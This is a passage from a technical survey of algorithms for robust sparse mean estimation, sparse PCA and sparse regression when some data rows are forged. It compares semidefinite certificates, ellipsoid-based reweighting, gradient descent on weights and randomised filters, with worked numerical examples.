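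Gradient samples do not have this property. Near β*, a clean gradient sample is a normal vector multiplied by the noise ξ of its row, so a row with large noise has large values in every coordinate. For example, a matrix B with 400 diagonal entries of 1/20 and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 1. On normal data, its score has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1.4. On clean gradient samples, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 28, which can be wide enough to conceal forged rows. The witness of the semidefinite relaxation has trace 1, so its scores on clean gradient samples are much less spread out, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of at most 2.8. The proofs for the faster check therefore do not carry over to regression, although an analyst could still use it as a quick test that sometimes makes the relaxation unnecessary.

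### Power iteration with truncation

Another way to avoid the relaxation is to adapt power iteration. The truncated power method multiplies a vector by S, keeps the r largest coordinates in absolute value, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Its outcome depends on where it starts, so Kumar and colleagues start it once from each of the d inputs and return the final vector with the largest variance. They assume that the leading eigenvector of the true covariance is k-sparse and that the second eigenvalue is at most 0.9 times the first. They then prove that the method works with about k² rows, up to logarithms, and on the order of nd² operations. They also give examples in which simpler methods fail under these assumptions, including picking the inputs with the largest variances.

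Forged data can violate both conditions. The adversary can give a dense direction more variance than any sparse one, and the covariance matrix of a few thousand rows generally has no sparse leading eigenvector even if the true covariance does. The truncated power method can then miss the sparse direction completely. For every sufficiently large k, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, by Iakovidis and Pensia, constructs a covariance matrix that has variance 2 along a k-sparse direction. On this matrix, the truncated power method only reaches vectors with variance below 0.8, from any starting input and after any number of steps.

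The construction uses decoy groups of inputs. Starting from one of the k target inputs, the first multiplication keeps all k target inputs and a group F of inputs linked to the starting one. In the next multiplication, the contributions from F cancel those of the other k − 1 target inputs, and another group G, linked to F, replaces them. From then on the method stays on G, where the variance is low. Further decoy groups divert the runs that start outside the target. The construction therefore rules out the method as a general certificate. It is consistent with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which assumes a sparse leading eigenvector and uses fresh rows in every iteration.

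### Searching the graph of large covariances

The truncated power method fails on this matrix only because it continues. After one multiplication it has already found all k target inputs, and computing the largest eigenvalue of S on the inputs kept at that point would give at least 2. The algorithm of Iakovidis and Pensia is built on this observation. It solves a problem with a gap. For data scaled so that the threshold is 1, it must either certify that no k-sparse direction has variance above 2 or return a witness with variance at least 1. The algorithm works as follows:

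1. If a single input has variance above 1, return that input as the witness.
2. For each input, take its r largest covariances, scale them to a unit vector u, and return u if the variance along it exceeds 1.
3. Otherwise, start from each input in turn and collect the inputs that step 2 kept for it, then the inputs kept for those, and so on for L rounds.
4. Solve the semidefinite relaxation on each collected set separately, and return the best matrix if its value is at least 1.

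If no step returns a witness, no k-sparse direction has variance above 2.

The proof treats the inputs as a graph and connects two of them if their covariance is at least a small τ in absolute value. If step 2 returns nothing, each input has few neighbours. Let z be the vector of the r covariances that step 2 kept for input i, so that u = z/‖z‖. The covariance between input i and the projection onto u is ‖z‖. Its square is at most the product of the two variances, which are both at most 1, so the squares of the kept covariances sum to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of them can therefore be as large as τ in absolute value. If r exceeds 1/τ², step 2 has kept every neighbour of every input.

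The inputs of a k-sparse direction v of variance R can lie in several unconnected parts of the graph. Covariances between different parts are below τ, so together they contribute at most τ(|v₁| + … + |v_d|)² ≤ τk to the variance, which is 1/4 when τ = 1/(4k). At least one of the connected parts therefore has a variance of at least R − 1/4 on its own. A search that starts inside this part and follows the connections will find all of it.

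The part may be a long chain, though, and following it for k rounds could collect about r^k inputs. Iakovidis and Pensia show that a few rounds are enough. Let A be the covariance matrix of the k inputs with all entries below τ set to zero, and let Λ be its largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of A^L is at least Λ^L, so the squares of the entries of A^L sum to at least Λ^(2L), and one of its k columns has length at least Λ^L/√k. That column depends only on inputs within L steps of the column's own input. The largest eigenvalue of A restricted to those inputs is therefore at least Λ/k^(1/(2L)). For k = 10, the bound loses a factor of 3.2 with one round and 1.3 with four. The factor is close to 1 when the number of rounds is proportional to log k.

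The total running time is of order d² + d·k^(O(log k)), given the covariance matrix. The first term dominates when k is very small compared with d, which is not the case in the running example. With k = 10, the gap between 1 and 2 requires τ to be below 1/(2k) = 0.05, so r must exceed 400. Two rounds could then collect 160,000 inputs, but there are only 10,000, so the worst-case guarantee gives no speed-up at this size.

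The search would be much easier on typical data if it followed only actual connections. With 18,400 clean rows, chance covariances stay below about 0.045, so most inputs would have no neighbours. The paper's main open question is whether a running time of d² times a fixed power of k is possible.

The speed comes partly from letting step 2 return a witness with about k² non-zero coordinates instead of k. For light-tailed data, this requires no more rows, because checking directions with k² non-zero coordinates takes about k² log d rows, as many as the relaxation already needs. For heavy-tailed data, the guarantee requires k⁴ log d/ε rows.

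A test that only distinguishes 1 from 2 is too coarse to detect an excess of order ε above a clean variance of 1, so Iakovidis and Pensia first subtract most of the clean variance from the diagonal of S. For example, variances of 1.5 and 1 differ by a factor of 1.5, but after subtracting 0.9 from every diagonal entry they become 0.6 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of 6. This works if every sparse direction starts with a variance of at least 0.9, so the proof needs stability to limit how far deletions can lower the variance.

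For very large d, even computing all the covariances can take too long. Pensia gave the first algorithm for robust sparse mean estimation that avoids computing them all. It uses a method by Gregory Valiant that finds the strongly correlated pairs of inputs without comparing every pair, provided that not too many pairs are weakly correlated. The algorithm checks this condition by sampling about d^1.5 pairs at random. If many of them are correlated, it can easily build a sparse witness from the correlated pairs. Otherwise, Valiant's method applies.

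For any whole number q, the algorithm runs in time d^(1.62 + 3/q), up to factors that depend on k and ε, and needs about (k/ε)^(2q) log d rows. The exponent is below 2 only when q is at least 8, which would require more than 10³⁷ rows in the running example. Iakovidis and Pensia combine the same idea with their graph search and reach a running time of d^1.72 k^(O(log k)), but this also needs many more rows than the slower version.

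They expect similar speed-ups for sparse regression but have not worked them out. The gradient samples add two difficulties. First, the amount to subtract from the diagonal would depend on σ and on the length of the current gradient, which the analyst has to estimate from the same corrupted rows. Second, the proof would have to establish stability for samples with heavier tails than the light-tailed case allows. The guarantee for heavy-tailed data gives an error of order √ε, no better than that of the existing filter.

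## Reweighting the samples with the ellipsoid method

When the relaxation returns a matrix H* that shows too much variance, the analyst has to reduce the influence of the rows responsible. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) did this for the mean of a normal distribution, both by deleting rows and by reweighting them. Reweighting searches for weights under which the data have the covariance that clean data would have. Du and colleagues adapted this method to sparse problems in 2017, and Liu and colleagues then used it inside the gradient loop.

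### Weights in place of deletions

The weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative, sum to 1 and are each at most 1/((1 − 2ε)n). With 2,000 rows and ε = 0.05, the plain average gives every row a weight of 1/2,000, and the cap is 1/1,800. The ideal weights w* give 1/1,900 to each of the 1,900 clean rows, which is below the cap, and 0 to the 100 forged rows. The cap uses 2ε rather than ε because under Huber contamination the number of forged rows is random and may exceed εn. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the slightly lower cap 1/((1 − ε)n), and the choice affects only constants.

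Without a cap, the search could put all the weight on a single forged row, which would have zero variance. With the cap, the 100 forged rows together hold at most ε/(1 − 2ε) of the weight, or 5.6%. The rest has to spread over nearly all the clean rows, so by stability their weighted mean and covariance are close to the true ones.

Call a weight vector good if the weighted covariance of the gradient samples around G is close to the clean covariance F(G) in every 20-sparse direction. Because the centre G is fixed, this covariance is linear in the weights, so the good weight vectors form a convex set. Every good weight vector gives an accurate weighted mean, because a large shift in the mean would produce excess variance. Although the definition uses G, the vector being estimated, the ellipsoid method can still be applied because it requires only a routine that rejects a bad weight vector and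 returns a hyperplane separating it from the ideal weights.

### How the ellipsoid method searches

The method maintains an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, that is certain to contain the target. It starts with a ball containing all permitted weight vectors. Each step tests the ellipsoid's centre. If the centre breaks one of the simple rules, for example because a weight is negative, that rule determines which half of the ellipsoid to discard. Otherwise the method calls the separation oracle, which either accepts the centre and ends the search or returns a hyperplane with the target on one side. After either kind of cut, the method replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one containing the half where the target lies, then repeats.

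In two dimensions, half of a disc of radius 1 fits inside an ellipse with semi-axes of 2/3 and 1.15, whose area is 77% of the disc's. In N dimensions, a step is guaranteed only to shrink the volume to about e^(−1/(2N)) of its previous value, a reduction of 0.025% for 2,000 weights. The method needs on the order of N² log(R/r) steps, where R and r are the radii of the starting ball and the target.

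This logarithm is modest only if the target is not too small. Du and colleagues show that a weight vector can differ slightly from a good one and still give an accurate mean, with a tolerance inversely proportional to the length of the longest gradient sample. A forged row could make that length enormous, so they first delete rows with extremely long inputs or large responses. In the running example, if the chance of deleting a clean row is to be 1%, the limit on the length of x is about 42,000. Clean rows have a length of about 100, so the deletion does nothing against a careful adversary and only keeps the number of ellipsoid steps under control.

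### One call of the oracle

The oracle receives a weight vector w and the gradient samples at the current β. In the running example, it works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted mean of the gradient samples and keep only its 40 largest coordinates. The result is Ĝ.
2. Compute the weighted covariance of the samples around Ĝ.
3. Subtract F(Ĝ), the covariance that clean gradient samples would have if their mean were Ĝ.
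4. Solve the relaxation for the difference, which gives the value λ* and the matrix H*.
5. If λ* is at most a threshold of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²), accept the weights and return Ĝ as the gradient estimate.
6. Otherwise, give each row the score τᵢ = (gᵢ − Ĝ)ᵀH*(gᵢ − Ĝ) and return a hyperplane based on these scores.

For any other weight vector w′, the function that defines the hyperplane is

ℓ(w′) = Σ w′ᵢτᵢ − trace(F(Ĝ)H*) − λ*.

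Since λ* is itself the weighted average score under w minus the same trace, this simplifies to

ℓ(w′) = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)τᵢ.

The current weights lie on the hyperplane, and the method keeps the side where ℓ is negative, which contains the weight vectors with a lower average score than the current weights.

In the earlier example, the forged rows lie 4 units out along a hidden sparse direction, and the average score under equal weights is 1.76. Subtracting the clean variance of 1 gives the oracle λ* = 0.76. The ideal weights have an average score of 1.04, so they lie well inside the half of the ellipsoid that the method keeps. If the threshold is 0.05, the forged rows' share of the weight has to fall from 5% to about 0.3% before the oracle accepts the weights, which reduces their shift of the mean from 0.2 to about 0.01. Forged rows that lie only 1 unit out raise the variance by 0.0475, so the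 oracle accepts them at full weight, and they shift the mean by 0.05.

### Why no cut removes the ideal weights

The search succeeds only if every hyperplane leaves the ideal weights in the half that the method keeps. This requires the average score of the clean rows to be lower than the average over all rows under the current weights, whatever the forged rows look like.

Let e be the distance between Ĝ and G. The current average score is λ* above the value predicted from F(Ĝ). The clean rows' average can also exceed this value, but only by a limited amount, for three reasons. Random variation adds at most a term of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²) when there are enough rows. Measuring distances from Ĝ instead of G adds about e². F(Ĝ) may also be lower than F(G), by at most 4‖G‖e + 2e².

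Du and colleagues show that λ* is larger than the sum of these terms. If e is at most of order ε(‖G‖ + σ), all the terms are of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²), and λ* is larger because the oracle rejects only when λ* exceeds a large enough multiple of this. If e is greater, forged rows must have caused the error, and λ* is at least of order e²/ε. This is more than the terms in e² because ε is small, and more than 4‖G‖e because e is larger than a multiple of ε‖G‖. The oracle therefore accepts the ideal weights. If it rejected them, they would lie on the returned hyperplane, where ℓ is zero, but ℓ is negative at the ideal weights.

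The original proof is for Huber contamination. Under ε-corruption, the entrywise accuracy it uses can fail, but the conclusion still holds because deleting clean rows cannot raise the total score of the clean rows. Dividing this total by 0.95n instead of n raises the average by a factor of 1.053. This adds a term of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²), which a somewhat higher threshold can absorb.

### The σε guarantee

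When the oracle accepts, the squared error of the weighted mean on any set of 20 coordinates is at most about ε times the threshold. A threshold of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²) therefore gives a squared gradient error of order ε²(‖G‖² + σ²), and the loop ends with an error of order σε.

The oracle can use such a low threshold only because it subtracts the known covariance. Without the subtraction, λ* near β* would be about σ² even for the ideal weights, so the oracle would reject all weights at a threshold of 0.05σ². The filter does not subtract the covariance, so its error is of order σ√ε.

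The subtraction uses Ĝ, which the adversary can influence. Forged rows that make Ĝ too long raise the predicted variance, which hides some of the variance they add. At β = 0 in the running example, ‖G‖ is 3.16, so an error of e in the direction of G raises the prediction by 12.6e + 2e². To cause this error, the forged rows must add an excess variance of e²/ε, or 20e². The higher prediction hides all of this excess when e is below 0.70. The effect shrinks as β improves. Once ‖G‖ is 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.02, which is less than the error of 0.05 that the threshold permits anyway.

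The guarantee requires about k² log d / ε² rows per step. With n rows per step, even if n is smaller than this, the error is of order σ times the larger of √(k² log d / n) and ε. For the running example, the table compares this error with the filter's guarantee and the lowest error any method can achieve.

| Rows per step | Ellipsoid method | Filter | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,400 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
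| 36,800 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 92,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 368,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

At 18,400 rows, the ellipsoid method has the same guarantee as the filter but takes longer to run, so it is worth using only when there is plenty of data.

### A flawed lemma and its repair

Liu and colleagues found and repaired an error in the original proof. One of the proof's lemmas states that λ* is at least the largest absolute difference between the weighted covariance and its predicted value along any sparse direction. Their counterexample has two inputs, sparsity 1, clean covariance I, and two equally weighted samples, (2.5, 0) and (0, 0). The mean is (1.25, 0), so the first input has variance 1.25² = 1.5625 and the second has variance 0. Subtracting the predicted variance of 1 leaves 0.5625 and −1. The largest absolute difference is therefore 1, but the relaxation maximizes the signed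 difference and returns 0.5625.

The error left a gap in the proof. The next step showed that an inaccurate mean makes the greatest absolute difference large, but if that difference could be a shortfall in variance, λ* might stay small and the oracle might accept bad weights.

Liu and colleagues show that an inaccurate mean makes the variance too high along some sparse direction. Let t be the error of the weighted mean on the 20 coordinates where it is largest. Stability limits how much of this error the clean rows can cause, so the forged rows must contribute at least t/1.1. The proof allows the forged rows up to 2ε of the weight, so moving the mean this far adds at least (t/1.1)²/(2ε) to the variance along some direction within the 20 coordinates. By stability, the clean rows alone supply nearly all the variance predicted along that direction, so the total exceeds F(G) by at least t²/(3ε).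 Measuring from Ĝ instead of G lowers this bound to t²/(4ε), and replacing F(G) with F(Ĝ) lowers it to t²/(5ε). The direction is sparse, so the relaxation includes it, and λ* is at least t²/(5ε).

This one-sided bound is enough for the rest of the proof, but it holds only for very small ε. Measuring from Ĝ can lower the bound by up to 24t², and t²/(3ε) − 24t² is at least t²/(4ε) only if ε ≤ 1/288, or about 0.35%. The constants are probably loose, but the proof as written does not cover the running example, where ε = 5%.

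The two samples in the counterexample are also far from stable. When the clean rows are stable, the variance along a sparse direction can fall below F(G) by at most a term of order ε, up to logarithms, so the false lemma is nearly true in the cases where the algorithm is supposed to work.

### Cost and dependence on the covariance formula

Liu and colleagues' figure of d² oracle calls is enough only when the table has no more rows than inputs. The method searches over one weight per row, so the number of calls grows as n², which is about 1.4 × 10¹¹ for 368,000 rows. At a minute per call, one gradient step would take 260,000 years. Storing the ellipsoid, an n × n matrix, would take about a terabyte of memory. Newer cutting-plane methods solve the same kind of search problem with about n calls, ignoring logarithmic factors, but 368,000 calls would still take more than eight months per gradient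 step.

The method also needs the covariance formula to be accurate to within about ε. Suppose the inputs have variance 1.1 instead of 1 along some sparse direction. Near β*, clean gradient samples then have variance 1.1σ² there. Even with the ideal weights, the variance exceeds the formula's value by 0.1σ², twice the threshold of 0.05σ², so the oracle rejects these weights and its hyperplanes may cut them off. Underestimating σ by 5% has the same effect, because it lowers σ² by about 10%. Overestimating σ by 5% lets the forged rows add more variance without being detected, and the error they can cause rises from 0.05 to about √(0.05 × 0.15) ≈ 0.09. If Σ is unknown, the analyst cannot compute the formula, and Liu and colleagues use the filter instead.

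### Finding weights by gradient descent

Another way to find good weights is to define a measure of how bad they are and reduce it by gradient descent. In *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021) do this for sparse mean estimation when the clean data have covariance I. They subtract I from the weighted covariance, then choose k rows and k entries in each to make the sum of the squared entries as large as possible. Their measure, f(w), is the square root of this sum. It is at least as large as the weighted variance's deviation from 1 along any k-sparse direction. Computing it requires only sorting, not solving a relaxation.

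The function f is not convex, because the weighted covariance is centred at the weighted mean, which changes with the weights. Mixing two weight vectors in equal parts, when their means differ by m, adds m²/4 to the variance along the line between the means. A point between two good weight vectors can therefore be bad. Gradient descent on a nonconvex function can get stuck far from the optimum, but Cheng and colleagues prove that every stationary point of f, meaning one from which no small permitted move lowers f appreciably, gives an accurate mean.

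The proof considers what happens when bad weights w move a fraction η of the way towards the ideal weights w*. The new covariance is

Σ_new = (1 − η)Σ_w + ηΣ_w* + η(1 − η)(μ_w − μ_w*)(μ_w − μ_w*)ᵀ,

where μ_w and μ_w* are the two weighted means. Without the last term, f would fall steadily along the way. The last term could offset this decrease, but it is small, since a difference between the means requires a much larger excess of variance. Its contribution to f is at most about 4εη f(w). At ε = 0.05, the move therefore reduces f to about (1 − 0.8η)f(w), apart from a term that matters only when f(w) is already nearly as low as at the ideal weights. Bad weights thus always have a downhill direction, and gradient descent can go downhill without knowing w*.

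In each step, the algorithm scales the k² selected entries to form a matrix Y with Frobenius norm 1 and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of f with respect to a row's weight is the row's score (g − μ_w)ᵀY(g − μ_w), up to a constant shared by all rows. The algorithm lowers the weights of high-scoring rows relative to the others, then moves to the nearest weight vector that respects the cap. At the end, it keeps the k largest coordinates of the weighted mean. This increases the error by at most a factor of √5, compared with a factor of 5 in the thresholding lemma of Du and colleagues.

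For normal data, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε) with about k² log d / ε² rows. Cheng and colleagues claim the same for all subgaussian data, but their proof is one of the two in which Iakovidis and Pensia found the misuse of the Hanson–Wright inequality. The bound on the number of steps is d⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors, or 4 × 10¹⁸ in the running example. That is far more than the ellipsoid method needs, although Cheng and colleagues call the bound loose and did not try to improve it.

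The evidence that the method is practical therefore comes from experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran on synthetic data, using a computer with a 1.6 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. They compared gradient descent with the 2019 filter based on the largest covariances. In one attack, half of the forged points have their mean shifted by 1 on k inputs, which raises the variances of those inputs. The other half have extra variance on all the remaining inputs, so that no variance stands out. Under this attack, gradient descent was more accurate than the filter when there were few samples or when k was small. The two performed equally well under two other attacks. Simply removing distant points gave an error that grew as ε√k.

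In another attack, the adversary replaces the points furthest out on one side of a sparse direction with points on the other side. Even an estimator that knew which points were forged had an error of order ε√log(1/ε), because the deleted clean points were not a random sample.

The theorems cover sparse means and sparse PCA but not regression, and applying them to gradient samples would weaken the guarantee. Near β*, an adversary can delete the 5% of rows with the largest noise. The remaining clean gradient samples then have variance 0.76σ² in every direction, which is 0.24σ² too low. The norm in f combines this shortfall over 20 diagonal entries, giving a deviation of 0.24σ² × √20 = 1.1σ². Under the sparse-mean theorem, this deviation gives an error of order √(0.05 × 1.1)σ = 0.23σ, compared with 0.11σ for a deviation of 0.24σ². The ratio of the two errors grows in proportion to k^(1/4).

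Replacing f with the value of the relaxation would avoid this loss, because the relaxation's matrices have trace 1 and do not add up the shortfalls. According to Cheng and colleagues, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt observed in 2020 that the stationary points of this objective also give accurate sparse means. But each gradient step would require solving the relaxation again, which f was designed to avoid.

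## Removing samples with a filter

A filter deletes suspicious samples instead of searching for good weights. Liu and colleagues designed one for the gradient loop because the ellipsoid method is slow and needs an accurate formula for the covariance of clean gradient samples. Their filter solves the relaxation at most about 1.5εn times per gradient step and needs only a rough upper bound on the clean variance, but its error is of order σ√ε instead of σε. Later filters reduce the error to order ε, but their proofs require normal or similarly light-tailed data, and gradient samples have heavier tails.

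### One pass of the randomised filter

At each gradient step, the filter starts with the gradient samples of all n rows. In the running example, one pass works as follows:

1. Average the remaining samples and keep only the 40 largest coordinates. The result is Ĝ.
2. Compute the covariance of the remaining samples around Ĝ.
3. Solve the semidefinite relaxation for this covariance, which gives the value λ* and the matrix H*.
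4. If λ* is below a threshold of order ‖G‖² + σ², stop and return Ĝ as the gradient estimate.
5. Otherwise, give each sample the score τᵢ = (gᵢ − Ĝ)ᵀH*(gᵢ − Ĝ).
6. Delete one sample at random, with probability proportional to its score, and start the next pass.

The filter does not subtract F(Ĝ) because that could make a score negative, and a negative number cannot serve as a probability. Liu and colleagues note that deleting a fixed number of samples per pass, instead of one, also works and saves time in practice.

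The threshold depends on ‖G‖² + σ², which Liu and colleagues assume the analyst knows. When Σ is the identity, the residual xᵀβ − y of a clean row is normal with this variance, so the analyst can estimate it roughly by taking the median of the absolute residuals, dividing it by 0.6745 and squaring the result. Replacing 5% of the rows can move the median no further than the 45th or 55th percentile of the clean values, so the estimate stays within about 25% of the true value. The filter, unlike the ellipsoid method, can tolerate an error of that size in its threshold.

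### Why most deletions hit forged rows

Liu and colleagues prove that whenever λ* exceeds the threshold, the clean rows account for at most 1/γ of the total score, where γ is a constant of at least 4. A larger γ requires a higher threshold. With γ = 4, the forged rows account for at least 3/4 of the score, so each deletion removes a forged row with probability at least 3/4.

The proof compares two averages. The average score over all remaining rows is λ*, by the definition of H*. The clean rows' part of it is limited, as a short calculation shows. Let e be the distance between Ĝ and G. Since H* has no negative eigenvalues and trace 1, the score of a clean row is at most twice its score measured from G, plus 2e². Measured from G, the clean rows' average score is at most the largest eigenvalue of F(G), which is 2‖G‖² + σ², apart from a small sampling error. Deleting clean rows can only lower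 their total, whether the adversary or the filter does it. The clean rows therefore contribute at most about

4‖G‖² + 2σ² + 2e²

to λ*. If e² is at most ‖G‖² + σ², this is no more than 6(‖G‖² + σ²), and a threshold four times as high keeps the clean share below a quarter. If e² is larger, forged rows must have pulled Ĝ away from G, which adds variance of order e²/ε. The clean contribution is then at most 6e², a small part of λ* when ε is small.

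The last step uses the lemma whose constants restricted the ellipsoid method's proof to ε below about 0.35%, so the filter's proof does not formally cover ε = 5% either. The threshold of 24(‖G‖² + σ²) is also far higher than necessary. If the data are unlimited and the forged rows all lie at one distance along one sparse direction, they account for three quarters of the score once λ* reaches 4.5 times the clean variance.

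This argument uses only averages of the clean scores. A filter that always deleted the sample with the highest score would require a bound on individual clean scores, and some clean gradient samples have very large ones. With random deletion, a few such samples do little harm because their share of the total score is small.

### How many rows the filter deletes

Suppose the table has 20,000 rows, of which 1,000 are forged. If each deletion independently had a 3/4 chance of removing a forged row, removing all the forged rows would take about 1,333 deletions, about 333 of them clean rows. But the deletions are not independent, because each one changes H* and all the scores in the next pass. Liu and colleagues handle this with a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value.

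Let Y be the number of forged rows left plus three quarters of the number of deletions so far. It starts at 1,000. Each deletion adds 0.75, and with probability at least 3/4 it also subtracts 1, so on average Y does not increase. If the filter were still running after 1,467 deletions, Y would be at least 0.75 × 1,467 = 1,100, a rise of 100 or more. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far a supermartingale with limited steps can rise, makes this unlikely. In general, the filter stops within

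1.1 × γ/(γ − 1) × εn

deletions, or about 1.47εn when γ = 4, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in εn.

The published constants are too loose to be useful at this size. The proof allows each step of Y to deviate from its mean by up to 2, which gives a failure probability of e^(−0.85), or 43%. But each step can only change Y by +0.75 or −0.25, a range of 1. Using that range in the same inequality gives e^(−13.6), about one in a million.

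Even after 1,467 deletions, at most 1,000 of the remaining 18,533 rows, or 5.4%, would be forged. This is within the 2ε limit that the lemmas assume, so the argument holds for every deletion.

The filter usually stops well before it has removed every forged row. In the running example, the careful adversary forges rows with inputs of ±2 and responses of ±6.3. At β = 0, the largest clean variance along any direction is 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, and the threshold is 4.5 times that, or about 95. Ignoring sampling noise, λ* starts at 178 and the forged rows account for 87% of the score. The filter stops after deleting about 650 rows, about 545 of them forged. Forged rows then make up 2.4% of the table. The gradient step gives 0.68 on each true input and 0.30 on each decoy, so hard thresholding selects the ten true inputs instead of the decoys that the plain average selected.

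### The σ√ε guarantee

With about k² log d / ε rows per gradient step, the filter's squared gradient error is of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²), up to logarithms. The final error is then of order σ√ε, by the convergence theorem for the loop. In the running example, this means 18,400 fresh rows per step and an error of 0.22. The number of steps grows with log(‖β*‖/(σ√ε)).

The √ε comes from the stopping threshold. Near β*, the clean rows contribute about σ² to the total score, so the forged rows must contribute about 3σ² to make up three quarters of it. The threshold therefore has to be a constant multiple of σ², and an excess of that order allows a shift of order σ√ε, regardless of the number of rows.

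With a threshold of 4.5σ², 5% of rows can lie up to 8.7σ from the clean mean along a sparse direction, which shifts the mean by up to 0.43σ, not 0.22σ. Away from β*, the threshold must also allow for clean variances of up to 2‖G‖² + σ². The relative gradient error √α can then reach 0.65 at ε = 5%, above the limit of 0.5 in the proof for the loop. At ε = 1%, √α is 0.27 and the same recursion gives a final error of about 0.5σ, or 5σ√ε. These are worst-case bounds, and the careful adversary above does not come close to them in the first step.

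### Counting only the largest scores

Most clean rows have small scores, but these add up to a large part of the total. A filter can remove this part by setting all but the largest scores to zero, for example by keeping only the scores of the top 2ε fraction of rows. That fraction is large enough to include all the forged rows if they have the largest scores.

Counting only the highest scores makes a large difference for normal data. When forged rows lie 4 units out along a hidden direction, they account for 44% of the total score, but 72% if only the top 10% of rows keep their scores. The filter can therefore continue removing rows at a much lower variance. Even at 2.5 units out, where they shift the mean by about 0.13, forged rows still account for about half of the counted score.

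The tail of the clean data still limits the filter's accuracy. The most extreme ε fraction of clean normal values contributes variance of order ε log(1/ε). Excess variance below that level is hard to attribute to forged rows, so this kind of filter has an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Gradient samples have a heavier tail, and with that tail the forged rows 4 units out would make up only about 60% of the counted score.

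*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* uses the standard filtering framework but replaces the relaxation with fast certificates. It proves an error of order √ε for estimating the mean of heavy-tailed data, assuming only that the covariance has no eigenvalue above 1 and that each coordinate has a bounded fourth moment.

This theorem seems to cover regression, although Iakovidis and Pensia do not work that case out. At a fixed β, clean gradient samples divided by √(2‖G‖² + σ²) have a covariance with no eigenvalue above 1. Their fourth moments are bounded because the samples are products of normal variables, and their mean is sparse when Σ is the identity. A filter with fast certificates should therefore give the same σ√ε error as the randomised filter. It would need about k⁴ log d / ε rows per step, or 1.8 million in the running example.

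### A linear and a quadratic test

In their 2019 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced random deletion with cut-offs based on the known tails of normal data. Their algorithm estimates a sparse mean when the clean data are normal with covariance I. It first checks a certificate based on the largest entries of S − I, where S is the sample covariance. If S fails, the algorithm selects the inputs that these entries involve, at most 400 when the mean has 20 non-zero coordinates. It then computes the largest eigenvalue λ of S − I on those inputs and the corresponding eigenvector v.

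If λ is itself large, the algorithm applies a linear test. It looks for a distance T such that the share of rows whose projection on v lies at least T + 3√(ελ) from the sample mean exceeds

9 × P(|z| ≥ T) + a small term,

where z is a standard normal variable. The extra 3√(ελ) allows for the error in the sample mean. If it finds such a T, it deletes every row beyond that distance. Clean rows in a good sample exceed T at most about three times as often as the normal distribution predicts, so at least about two thirds of the deleted rows are forged.

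In the 4-unit example with plenty of data, λ is 0.76 and the allowance is 0.58. At T = 3, the normal distribution puts 0.27% of values beyond T, so the test requires a little over 2.4% of the rows to lie beyond 3.58. The actual share is 3.0%, so the algorithm deletes 58% of the forged rows and only 0.04% of the clean ones in a single pass.

Forged rows can add a little variance in many directions without adding much in any one. Suppose the inputs include 190 separate pairs, and in each forged row the two entries of a pair are both 1.2 or both −1.2, chosen at random for each pair. This adds a covariance of only 0.072 per pair, and the excess variance along any direction stays below 0.1. But the 380 covariance entries have a combined norm of 1.4, far above the certificate's limit of 0.15, so the algorithm must find rows to delete.

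The quadratic test handles this case. It scores each row by

p(x) = ((x − m)ᵀA(x − m) − trace(A)) / ‖A‖,

where m is the sample mean, A contains the large entries of S − I and ‖A‖ is its Frobenius norm. On clean normal data this score has mean zero and standard deviation 1.4. In the example, every forged row scores about 28. The algorithm looks for a T above 6 such that the share of rows with |p(x)| ≥ T exceeds 9e^(−T/4), again plus a small term, and deletes those rows. At T = 25 the required share is 1.7%, and the forged rows alone make up 5%.

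The linear test runs first because the quadratic score, which measures each row from the sample mean, is reliable only if that mean is accurate on the inputs involved. When the linear test finds no large eigenvalue, the mean is accurate there. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the certificate still fails, the quadratic test must find a valid T. Each pass therefore either returns an estimate or removes more forged rows than clean ones.

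With about k² log d / ε² rows, the final error is of order ε√log(1/ε), or 0.09 in the running example. Computing S is the slowest part of a pass and takes about 37 seconds for 368,000 rows on the machine assumed earlier.

These cut-offs do not work for gradient samples. Their quadratic scores can have a standard deviation of 28, which is as large as the forged rows' score in the example. The linear test would also flag some clean samples as forged because their tail is heavier. An analyst could derive new cut-offs from the distribution of products of normal variables, but the quadratic test would lose much of its power.

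### Several sparse directions at once

A filter that examines one direction at a time cannot reduce the error below ε√log(1/ε). About an ε fraction of clean normal values lie further than order √log(1/ε) from the mean, so forged rows at that distance do not stand out. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, remove the logarithmic factor by examining several directions together. They adapt an earlier method for estimating means without assuming sparsity.

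A clean row is unlikely to be extreme in several perpendicular directions at once. Suppose forged rows lie 2 units out along each of three such directions, on a random side in each. If a filter uses one direction and deletes every row farther out than 99% of clean rows, about 60% of the deleted rows are forged. Applying the same rule to the sum of the three squared projections raises that share to about 78%.

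Filtering can stop when only a few directions have excess variance. The average is already accurate to order ε in all other directions, and a slower estimator can handle the few that remain.

In the sparse version, matrices with few non-zero entries take the place of directions. The algorithm gives every row a weight, initially 1, and repeats the following steps with r = log(1/ε), which is 3 at ε = 0.05:

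1. Compute the weighted covariance and subtract I. Find the k rows of this matrix, with k entries in each, that have the largest combined norm. Set aside all the inputs they involve.
2. Repeat the search among the other inputs until there are r such blocks.
3. If the average norm of the r blocks exceeds a multiple of ε, score each row with the sum of the r quadratic forms and set all scores below a cut-off of order log(1/ε) to zero.
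4. Multiply each weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ is the row's score and τ_max the largest score, and start again.

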